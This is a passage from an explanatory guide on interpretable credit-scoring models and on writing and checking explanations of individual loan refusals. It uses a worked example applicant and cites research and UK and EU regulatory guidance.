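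Rudin also describes a compromise that suits lenders. The model can be a list of conditions, such as "at least one recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears", any one of which is enough for a refusal. The full list might run to hundreds of lines, but the refusal letter needs to quote only the lines that applied, and those are the model's actual reasons. It should quote all of them, because an applicant who is told of only one could fix that problem and be refused again.

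### Seeing the formula and missing the error

Even when people can follow a model, they may not use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Some of them could see this formula:

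Price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

A second group saw a formula with eight inputs. Two more groups each saw the predictions of one of the models, but not its formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models' rounded predictions matched for all the ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

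People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and people who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The eight-input group also gave the least accurate price estimates, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The researchers found no significant difference in how closely people followed the short, visible formula and the hidden eight-input one, though they had expected people to follow the visible one more closely. Participants in the first experiment said they had slightly more confidence in the visible formula, but they did not act on that confidence. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

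The formula also makes large errors on unusual apartments, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it gives a price of about $1.5 million. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the error |
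|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before seeing any model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who could predict the model's inflated price might have stayed close to their own guess of it, or the numbers in the formula might have distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but the harm reappeared. It disappeared when a message told participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Distraction therefore seems the better explanation, though the experiments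 covered only one kind of model and one task.

The formula did help the researchers, who could see how much it added for each bathroom and so knew what sort of apartment would produce a large error. An interpretable model may be more valuable to the people who build and check a tool than to a layperson who encounters it once. Ana's lender could use the scorecard to find the applicants it scores inaccurately, such as those without a credit card, and warn the loan officer when one of them applies. The lender could also ask the officer to judge the application before seeing the score. The third experiment is consistent with that advice but did not test it on loan officers.

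### Trees and formulas in front of professionals

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood their models. For the task about pupils, they recruited 168 people who worked in education, and for the task about houses, 168 who worked in property, so the participants were closer to operators than to laypeople. Each person used one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a linear formula or a decision tree, which is a diagram of successive yes-or-no questions. The black box was a random forest, which combines the results of many trees. Some participants saw it with a feature attribution for the case and others without one, but everyone received a summary of which inputs mattered most overall.

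Participants predicted the model's answer for one pupil or house, then named the model's most important input. The interpretable models as a group did not differ significantly from the black boxes on either task. Yet participants in both studies rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

People had particular trouble with the decision tree. When 76 people named the most important input in the housing tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the grade of the house. Many had picked the input at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, although the summary showed which input mattered most. Of the 84 people who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the grade of the house.

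There is only weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. Participants made only one yes-or-no prediction per model, which they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The type of black box with the best results differed between the two studies, and in neither did it beat the decision tree by a statistically significant margin. The black box that did so well on the houses was XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, but no participant had to understand it. Participants saw a random forest instead, and its precision in the top quarter was 0.78, the same as the interpretable tree's.

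The study does show that users don't necessarily understand a model just because it is called interpretable. A lender that printed Ana's formula in her letter could confuse her more than one that wrote, "You were using 60 per cent of your card limit, and this lowered your score more than anything else."

### When a language model is easier to predict than a word count

Some complex models are easy to predict. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how the algorithm worked. After some practice with feedback, the participants saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher.

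The researchers proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, compact if its behaviour fits together as a single idea, and aligned if a person who applies the idea gets the same results as the algorithm.

| What ranked the posts | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How factual the post sounds, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
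| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| How caring the post is, as rated by a less accurate language model | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants chose correctly 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time when it did not. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Even for the hardest to predict of the algorithms that met all three conditions, participants were right 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with only 61.6 per cent for the easiest of the rest.

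Counting first-person pronouns is easy, but few people looking at political posts think of doing it. They look at likes, dates and party politics instead. Of the participants whose algorithm did not use likes, views or other engagement, 44 per cent still thought that engagement mattered. GPT-4o performs a huge number of calculations to judge whether a post sounds factual, but people can make a similar judgement themselves, so they can predict its ranking without knowing anything about the calculations.

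The pronoun count failed because people had to guess the rule. If one sentence had told them the rule, they could have applied it easily. A lender can likewise name card use in its letter to Ana, so an input that applicants would not think of is not a reason to reject a simple model. A formula that does not form a single idea is harder to explain in one sentence.

### What a correct prediction leaves out

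People can predict an algorithm's rankings without understanding how it makes them. About 8 per cent of the participants got at least 80 per cent of their answers right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. One person always put the shorter post first and was right 87 per cent of the time, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. In this set of posts, length happened to correlate with those measures.

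The same could happen with loans. An applicant might notice that the lender refuses most people who rent, and predict its decisions quite well from that. She would be wrong about the reason, though. The lender gives points for years at an address, and renters tend to get fewer because they move more often. If she bought a home to improve her chances, she would start again at zero years and lose the points she had.

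The task was also easier than judging a loan decision. The researchers took posts from near the top and bottom of the ranking, while disputes about loans often concern people close to the cut-off. Participants saw many examples, whereas Ana sees only the decision about herself. They also didn't need to know which facts an organisation holds, or whether those facts are true, to pick the higher of two posts. Popowski and colleagues note that spotting errors and explaining behaviour require other kinds of understanding, often including knowledge of how the algorithm works internally.

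A lender could, for example, ask a language model to rate each applicant's "financial responsibility". Applicants might predict the ratings fairly well because they share a general idea of what the term means. But the lender still couldn't truthfully tell Ana how many points she lost for the late payment, or what would bring her to the cut-off.

### What the public prefers

If the accuracy gap is real, the lender has to weigh it against interpretability, and public opinion offers some guidance. In seven studies that Nussberger and colleagues published in 2022, the 2,475 participants valued interpretability in a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

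Two citizens' juries in the UK in 2019 gave a more divided answer. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing evidence and deliberating before they voted. They chose among three systems, where the more accurate a system was, the less it explained. For stroke diagnosis and kidney transplants, the jurors favoured accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanation at least as much weight. They thought explanations help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find.

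A loan decision seems closer to recruitment than to stroke diagnosis. Ana can change her card use and apply again, so an explanation is useful to her in a way it often isn't to a patient in an emergency. But both projects presented the conflict between accuracy and explanation as a given. Someone who would accept an unexplained diagnosis for a large gain in accuracy might not accept an unexplained loan refusal for a gain of one percentage point.

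### Making the choice

The lender can settle the matter in six steps.

1. Choose the measure of accuracy before training anything, and make it match the decision. For a lender this might be the share of approved borrowers who fail to repay. Overall accuracy would have hidden the seven-point gap on the houses.

2. Build an interpretable model in earnest. Try a scorecard, a rule list and an additive model, tune them as carefully as the black box, and test all of them on applicants whose records played no part in the training. Rudin warns that researchers often put less effort into the simple model, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

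3. Convert the gap into people and money. If the lender makes 5,000 loans a year and the black box would lower the default rate from 4.0 to 3.8 per cent, it would prevent ten defaults. Check whether the gap persists when the models are trained again on different samples, and whether it falls on a particular group of applicants.

4. Try to close the gap. Look at the cases that only the black box gets right and ask what the simple model lacks. The answer may be one more input, such as whether the applicant has a credit card at all.

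5. Test the remaining candidates on people like those who will use them or receive their decisions. Applicants should try the tasks that the lender set for its refusal letter, and loan officers should also see some cases that the model gets badly wrong. Shorten any formula that people find confusing, or leave it out of the letter and state its result in words.

6. If the two models perform equally well, use the interpretable one. Rudin suggests making this a legal requirement for certain high-stakes decisions. If the black box is better by an amount that matters, the lender must still show that it can give each applicant true and specific reasons, as US law already requires for credit. If it can do that and chooses the black box, it should publish the accuracy of both models, which is Rudin's milder proposal, so that outsiders can judge whether the gain was worth it.

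## Writing an explanation of a single decision

Suppose the lender has kept its scorecard and now has to write to Ana. It could list the main reasons for the refusal, give each of her four inputs a share of the shortfall, or tell her what would have got her the loan. All three come from the same short formula, but the lender can end up blaming different things depending on which it chooses.

### A list of main reasons

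A reason list names the few inputs that counted most against an application. To choose them, the lender compares Ana's points for each input with the average for a reference group and picks the inputs where she fell furthest below that average.

The result depends on the group the applicant is compared with. Suppose the lender's applicants on average earn €40,000, use 30 per cent of their card limit, have half a late payment on record and have spent five years at the same address. Those who only just pass earn €55,000, but they use 50 per cent of their limit and have moved more recently.

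| Input | Ana | Average applicant | Difference in points | Applicants at the cut-off | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€ thousand) | 30 | 40 | −6 | 55 | −15 |
| Card use (%) | 60 | 30 | −15 | 50 | −5 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5 | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total score | 26 | 55 | −29 | 50 | −24 |

Ana's main problem is her card use when she is compared with the average applicant, but her income when she is compared with people at the cut-off, even though neither she nor the formula has changed.

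An American lender could lawfully send either list. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on Regulation B. Its *Comment for 1002.9* allows a lender to compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either, which is a loose standard because the two approved methods can give different results.

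The disagreement does Ana little harm because the lender can list every input that counted against her. It is a bigger problem for a lender with 200 inputs and space for about four reasons, because the choice of reference group could determine whether card use appears in the letter at all. That lender should choose the comparison before it sees any applications, so that nobody can pick the more convenient reason afterwards. It should also tell the applicant which comparison it used, with a short phrase such as "compared with the average applicant".

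Comparing Ana with people at the cut-off and comparing her with the average applicant are both defensible. Her differences from people at the cut-off add up to exactly the 24 points she lacked, but card use nearly disappears from that list only because those people have high card balances too. The average applicant is probably easier for a layperson to picture.

The lender should not take the reasons directly from the formula, because that amounts to comparing Ana with someone whose inputs are all zero. Income always adds points, so with this method a low income could never be a reason for refusal, even for an applicant who earned almost nothing.

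Under the commentary, the lender must also list every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness an applicant may not see, such as the age of her car. If Ana had passed the scorecard but a loan officer had turned her down, the reasons would have to come from the officer's assessment. If her score had fallen in a grey band where an officer makes the final decision, the lender would need reasons from both the scorecard and the officer's assessment. A lender that buys a credit score can't just copy the factors that lowered it, because those explain the bureau's score rather than the lender's refusal.

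### Giving each input a share

The differences in the table cover every input, so they are a feature attribution. They are also the simplest case of Shapley values. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Here, the players are Ana's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between her score and a baseline applicant's.

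1. Start with the baseline applicant's inputs and score.
2. Replace the inputs with Ana's one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each replacement.
3. Do this again for every possible order of replacement. Four inputs can come in 24 orders.
4. Average the movements for each input.

On the scorecard the order makes no difference, because a given change in card use moves the score by the same amount whatever Ana earns. The whole procedure therefore shrinks to one line:

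Share of an input = weight × (input − baseline input)

For card use, against the average applicant, this gives −0.5 × (60 − 30) = −15.

The averaging starts to matter when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducted a further 10 points from anyone who had both used more than half of their limit and made a late payment. Ana would score 16. The extra 10 points count against whichever of the two inputs is added second. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each takes 5 points. Card use now accounts for −20 and the late payment for −9, and the shares of all the inputs still add up to the 39-point gap between Ana and the average applicant.

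That is a reasonable way to divide blame, but a poor guide to what Ana would gain by clearing her record. Without the late payment, she would have avoided both the ordinary 8-point deduction and the whole extra penalty, and scored 18 points higher. Someone who read "late payment: −9" as that gain would underestimate it by half.

The number of possible orders for two hundred inputs has 375 digits, so programs use shortcuts. The most common software is SHAP. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul warn in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) that SHAP's approximate versions can be less faithful than the exact calculation.

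LIME, another widely used program, makes many slightly altered copies of Ana's application, has the black box score each one, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies most like Ana's application most heavily. The weights of that small model are the explanation. LIME would add almost nothing to an explanation of the scorecard, since a linear model already fits it everywhere. For a complicated model, the explanation depends on which altered copies LIME happened to generate, so two runs can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

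### The smallest change that crosses the line

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without the company having to reveal its model. For Ana, the lender has to find the nearest case that it would have approved:

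Find the inputs x′ that minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 50

Here x stands for Ana's actual inputs. She needs 24 more points, and she could have had them in several ways.

| Change | Size in raw units | Size relative to typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| Card use from 60 to 12 per cent | 48 | 2.4 |
| Income from €30,000 to €70,000 | 40 | 4.0 |
| No late payment, and card use from 60 to 28 per cent | 33 | 2.6 |
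| Time at address from 3 to 15 years | 12 | 4.0 |

To find the smallest change, the lender must first choose how to measure distance. If it adds up the raw numbers, the smallest change is for Ana to have stayed at her address for another twelve years. But counting income in euros instead of thousands turns the pay rise from a change of 40 into a change of 40,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by how much that input usually varies. The last column shows the results if applicants typically differ by 20 percentage points of card use, €10,000 of income, one late payment and three years at an address. On that measure, the change in card use is the smallest.

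The lender should give Ana a range by telling her that any card use from 0 to 12 per cent would have been enough. If it gave only the 12 per cent figure, she might wonder whether 5 per cent would be too low. With the scorecard, the lender can be certain of the range because lower card use always adds points. With a black box, it would have to check the range, since a model that approves someone at 12 per cent may still refuse her at 2 per cent.

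### Which changes Ana could make

The UK's data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to ask whether counterfactuals suit their tool and whether its inputs include things people can change. Ana can reduce her card use, but she can't undo a genuine late payment or add years at her address any faster. She could in principle more than double her income, and that might even be realistic if she were a trainee about to qualify, but the lender can't know that. The lender could leave such changes out, at the risk of guessing wrongly about someone's life, or offer two or three counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. A program called DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once for this purpose.

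Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan found in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that this kind of advice works only if several assumptions are true, and that usually nobody has checked them. One is that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action. But Ana, whose card limit is €5,000, could reach 12 per cent either by repaying €2,400 or by getting a higher limit and repaying nothing.

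Using training data alone to compare changes also assumes that how much applicants differ shows how hard each change would be for Ana. Dividing by typical variation makes 20 percentage points of card use equivalent to €10,000 of income, but the two changes may not be equally hard for her.

The advice also leaves out the effects a change would have beyond the loan. If Ana repays the €2,400 out of her savings, she may have nothing left to fix her boiler if it breaks. Improving one input can also worsen another. If she took a job paying €70,000 in another city and moved there, her years at an address would drop to zero and she would score 44. The lender would then refuse her again, even though she had done what the letter suggested.

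Barocas and his colleagues also pointed out that the advice assumes the model won't change. If the lender raised its cut-off to 55 next spring, Ana could reduce her card use to 12 per cent and still be turned down. Time can also help her, because after another year at her address she would need to reduce it only to 16 per cent. "Approved" may also cover quite different offers, since a lender might offer someone who scores 50 only its highest interest rate.

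Counterfactuals can still be useful, but the lender should write "would have" about the past and avoid any wording that a reader could take for a promise.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Lenders that use a black box must choose among these programs, and Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank them by how well they could support the explanations that the AI Act requires. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then identified which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation must include only the inputs that mattered and all of them, stay stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. They treated resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement and gave it half the weight. A method's overall score is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and brevity.

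The figures below come from applying their formula to their marks. Anchors, the only method not yet described, looks for a short rule that nearly always gives the same result, such as "income under €35,000 and card use over 55 per cent".

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
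| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, but the ranking deserves less weight than its two decimal places suggest, because the marks behind it are expert opinion and not measurements. ChatGPT produced the initial marks, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the leading methods kept their places, but they did not test changes to the marks.

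DiCE got 1 out of 5 for stability because repeated runs can return different counterfactuals. On Ana's scorecard, the lender can calculate the smallest change exactly, which removes this weakness. A stability mark of 4, the same as SHAP's, would bring DiCE level with SHAP at 0.80. SHAP's 4 is for a fixed model and a fixed applicant, but even with Ana and the formula fixed, her main reason moved from card use to income when the baseline changed.

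Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance, and they deliberately left out the step of putting the results into words. Article 86 also entitles people to know what role the system played in the procedure. No program can work that out from the model, so someone at the lender has to write that part.

### British guidance on the wording

Ana's lender could turn to British guidance for help with the wording, though UK law presumably doesn't cover her loan in euros. The main document is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. They published it in May 2020 as a statement of best practice (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). It has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The ICO still listed it as existing guidance in October 2026 (Rijo,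 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

The Act also changed the UK's rules on decisions that software makes alone, with effect from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. The final version had not appeared by mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Anyone relying on the draft should first check for a final version.

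*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's draft on automated decision-making (ADM), usefully separates the explanation of a decision from the privacy notice. Under the draft, a company can't meet its duty by repeating how its system works in general. It must tell the person what happened in her own case. For a loan, she might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The company should also tell her whether data from another organisation influenced the result.

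When the company tells her the decision, it must also explain how she can give her side, ask for a human review and contest the outcome. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, and must consider any new evidence she sends as well as the data the system used. The company has one month to act on her request, and can take up to two more months if the request is complex or she has made several.

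The older guidance is better on how to phrase a reason. ICO's *Task 4* reminds organisations that most of these models find correlations, not causes. Its example is a job applicant who spent several years caring for family full time. A model rejects her because long unemployment correlates with poor performance in its data, and a reviewer then has to ask whether that pattern applies to her.

Ana's lender can truthfully write that her card use lowered her score, but not that it makes her unreliable, because the formula contains no such finding about her. She may have put one large dental bill on the card and be paying it off on schedule, and a human reviewer should hear about circumstances like that.

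### The letter

The lender compares Ana with the average applicant and gives two counterfactuals, one based on the facts it has and another in case the late payment is a mistake. Ana, the company names and the dates are invented.

> Dear Ana,
>
> We are sorry, but we cannot give you the loan you asked for on 3 November. Software made this decision by scoring your application. You scored 26, and we lend to people who score 50 or more.
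>
> The main reason is that you were using 60 per cent of your credit card limit. Our average applicant uses 30 per cent. Three other things lowered your score compared with the average applicant: your income of €30,000 a year, one late payment, and the three years you have lived at your address.
>
> The card figure and the late payment come from a Meridian Credit report that covers the past 12 months. It shows that you paid your March bill from Northline Mobile late. If any of this is wrong, write to us at the address above and send any proof you have. We will correct it and score you again.
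>
> We would have approved the loan if you had been using 12 per cent of your card limit or less and everything else had been the same. If the late payment is a mistake, 28 per cent or less would have been enough. We cannot promise to approve a future application, because your situation or our rules may change.
>
> You can ask a member of our staff to look at this decision again, and they can change it. Tell them about anything you think we missed. Call the number above or write to us, and we will reply within one month.

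The letter leaves out the points for each input. Ana would need the formula to use them, and "−15" next to her card use could look like a fine. The lender can put the points on a second page for anyone who wants to check the sum.

The explanation includes the 28 per cent figure because correcting the late payment alone would not get Ana the loan. Without that sentence, she might spend weeks getting her record corrected, apply again and not understand why she was refused a second time. She should still get the late payment corrected, since other lenders will see it too.

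The text gives her the information she needs for each task the lender set earlier, such as naming the main reason and finding out where to send proof. Only a test with applicants can show whether they can do those tasks after reading it.

### What 194 developers wrote for patients

Few organisations have someone whose job is to write such letters, so the task often falls to the people who built the tool. In an experiment in the United States, reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) analysed the work of 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had already done jobs, internships or research in data science. The course had taught them the standard explanation tools and touched on the needs of different readers.

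The students received a model that grades photographs of the eye from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had to write a general explanation of the tool, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation of one diagnosis, such as a handout for a patient. The task took about eight hours. Everyone also received a policy that required plain language.

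In the first experiment, 124 students each worked under one of six versions of the policy, which differed in length and stated purpose. They were not graded on whether they followed it. The wording of the policy made little difference to what they wrote. Almost all of them illustrated the diagnosis with a picture that highlighted parts of the eye, usually made with Anchors or LIME, and often didn't explain how to read it. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

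In the second experiment, 70 students were graded on following the policy, and they complied with more of it. For example, more of them described the tool's limits, and more told readers how to report misuse. But the language was as hard to read as before. Across both experiments, only four of the explanations for patients met an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13) on a standard formula.

Nahar and colleagues judged that only someone who knew machine learning would understand 88 per cent of all the explanations. Two-thirds did not address the setting in which people would use the tool, and few of the patient handouts covered what the result meant for the patient or what to do next. About a fifth of the patient explanations used unexplained medical terms. Outright technical nonsense was rarer, at 7 per cent of the explanations for patients and 12 per cent of those for nurses.

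The researchers made these judgments themselves, without showing the texts to patients or nurses, and they suspect they may have been harsher than ordinary readers would be. The students also had no access to doctors, whom a company making a real device could consult. Still, the reading-level result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and many of the students admitted in their reflections that they didn't know how to write accessibly. One argued that engineers should spend their time on systems, not documentation.

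Some did write well for patients. One handout gave the diagnosis in a sentence, described what was happening in the retina and what it could lead to, and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. Even the good handouts contained more than the clinicians interviewed for the study would have wanted, such as instructions for reading the highlighted picture. By clinical norms, a patient should get the result, the personal data behind it, the next step, and a number to call if she has questions or thinks the result is wrong.

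## Checking that an explanation is true to the tool

Ana can check part of her refusal letter herself. She knows what she earns, and she can look up whether she paid her phone bill late. But she has no access to the tool, so she can't check whether her card use lowered her score more than anything else. Someone with access has to do that, such as a colleague of the letter's writer, an outside auditor or a regulator.

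An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the output. For the scorecard, checking this takes a few minutes of arithmetic. For a model that combines 200 inputs, the checker has to run an experiment, changing the inputs named in the explanation to see whether the output changes.

### Replacing inputs and watching the score

The checker can't leave an input blank, because the model needs a value for every one, so they usually substitute someone else's value. Replacing Ana's card use with the average applicant's 30 per cent raises her score from 26 to 41, while replacing her income with the average applicant's instead raises it only to 32. The letter's claim that card use was the main reason is therefore correct, at least in comparison with the average applicant.

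Borrowed values can produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The model's training data included no one like that, so its score for such a person may reveal little about how it scores real applicants.

Researchers have turned this experiment into a number in many ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight measures and show that some of them rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Three of the measures are easiest to follow for a model that scores the risk of default, where a higher score is a reason to refuse:

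- *Comprehensiveness* is how far the risk score falls when the checker replaces the inputs that the explanation names. A large fall is good, because it means that the refusal depended on them.
- *Sufficiency* is how far the risk score falls when the checker keeps the named inputs and replaces all the others. A small fall is good, because it means that the named inputs nearly account for the refusal on their own.
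- *Infidelity* is for explanations that give each input a number. The checker changes some inputs, compares the change in score that the numbers predict with the change that occurs, and averages the squared errors. A low result is good.

For Ana's scorecard, an explanation that does better on comprehensiveness also does better on sufficiency. Replacing her card use and income moves her score by 21 points, and replacing her other two inputs moves it by 8. These changes add up to the 29 points between her and the average applicant, as they would for any other choice of inputs, so a larger change from the first replacement always means a smaller change from the second.

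This stops being true when inputs interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. Her short credit history and high card use together add 4 to her risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Her missed payments add 3 and her recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on her record. Suppose the lender's notice has room for two reasons.

| Reasons in the notice | Fall in risk score when the checker replaces them | Fall when the checker replaces everything else |
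|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and credit enquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Card use and missed payments | 7 | 6.5 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two notices differently, even though both are calculated correctly. The notice with card use scores better on comprehensiveness, because replacing card use removes the whole joint effect. The notice with credit enquiries scores better on sufficiency, because card use adds nothing once the checker has replaced the short credit history.

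### What the notice is for

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation means. For example, a notice that lists card use and missed payments could mean that the refusal depended on them, that they were enough to cause it, or that correcting them would help the applicant most. Each meaning requires a different test, so the lender has to choose one before anyone can judge whether the notice is correct.

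They look for the answer in the purposes of the refusal notices that American law requires. Lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to act on illegal ones. They also wanted to show applicants where they fell short, so that applicants could improve their applications or correct errors. Both purposes require true reasons, but they don't always favour the same ones.

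Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley shares, and the bank later applied for a patent on the method. For the imagined applicant, the method splits the 4-point joint effect of card use and short credit history equally, giving each 2 points. The notice would then list missed payments, with 3 points, and credit enquiries, with 2.5. If someone had mistyped her card use, correcting it would take 4 points off her risk score, more than correcting either listed item, but the notice would give her no reason to check it.

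Ranking reasons by how much each correction would achieve alone can also fail. Suppose a lender adds a single penalty if an applicant has high card use, a missed payment, or both. For an applicant with both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason under this test. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that covers both cases. A cautious lender could run both tests and mention any input that matters a good deal in either test.

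They are more definite about whom to compare the applicant with, favouring a reference close to the pass mark over a much stronger applicant, because the notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. Ana's letter compares her with the average applicant, who scores 55, only slightly above the cut-off. Comparing her with people exactly at the cut-off would fit the question of why she failed, but if the letter then put income first, it would be less useful to her, because she can reduce her card balance more easily than she can double her salary.

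### What Ana can infer from a true explanation

An explanation can be faithful and still useless. For example, "We refused you because your score was below our cut-off" is accurate, but Ana learns nothing from it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) define mathematically what more an explanation has to provide, using a test that works by elimination.

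1. Start with every model that the lender might be using, as far as Ana knows. Call this set F.
2. Ana learns her result. Cross out every model that would have given her a different one. The models that remain are F(predict).
3. She reads the explanation. Cross out every model for which it would be false. The models that remain are F(explain).
4. Pick a random group of other applicants. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance of picking a group for which F(explain) allows fewer combinations of results than F(predict).

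An uninformative explanation doesn't let Ana rule out any combination of results for other applicants. That matters because she will use the explanation to think about another applicant, herself next year with a lower card balance.

The simplest case is a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input at Ana's exact figures. For the scorecard, these rates are the four weights. If Ana knows that the lender uses a linear formula, she can work out the starting value of 40 from the weights and her own score of 26, and then she can score anybody. But if she knows only that the model always stays within a hundredth of a point of some linear formula, the gradient is uninformative, because the model could have a tiny ripple at her exact figures with a slope unrelated to the general trend. For any group of other applicants, someone could add such a ripple without changing any of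 their results.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Suppose that the lender uses a black box and tells Ana, truthfully, that it would have approved her at 12 per cent card use. Both of these models fit that statement:

| Card use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (Ana) | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30% | Refuse | Approve |
| 12% | Approve | Approve |
| 11% | Approve | Refuse |
| 5% | Approve | Refuse |

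If the lender uses Model B and Ana repays slightly more than the letter suggested, the lender will refuse her again. If the lender had guaranteed that 12 per cent was the nearest figure it would have approved, she could have ruled out Model B, which approves her at 30 per cent. Günther and colleagues prove that nearest counterfactuals are informative even for very complex models, because every closer case must have the same result as the original. But the usual programs search for a close case without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Even a guarantee would cover only the figures between 12 and 60 per cent, so Ana still wouldn't know whether the lender would approve her at 11.

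| Explanation | Uninformative when the model could be | Informative when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with limited slopes | The slopes are limited and can't change quickly |
| Ordinary counterfactual | Any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the score can't change quickly and the lender also reports the score of the counterfactual case |
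| Nearest counterfactual | None of the types in the row above | The lender can guarantee that it is the nearest |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchors | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results for gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations. A consumer group with ten thousand refusal letters still couldn't conclude anything for certain about the next applicant.

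A lender with a complex credit model therefore has to supply a fact about the model along with the explanation. "Lower card use never counts against you" is a fact Ana can use, unlike "our trees are at most six questions deep". If the lender builds that rule into the model, what the explanation says about 12 per cent also holds for every lower figure, which rules out Model B. The lender has to build the rule in because a pattern that held in a few hundred tests might not hold for Ana.

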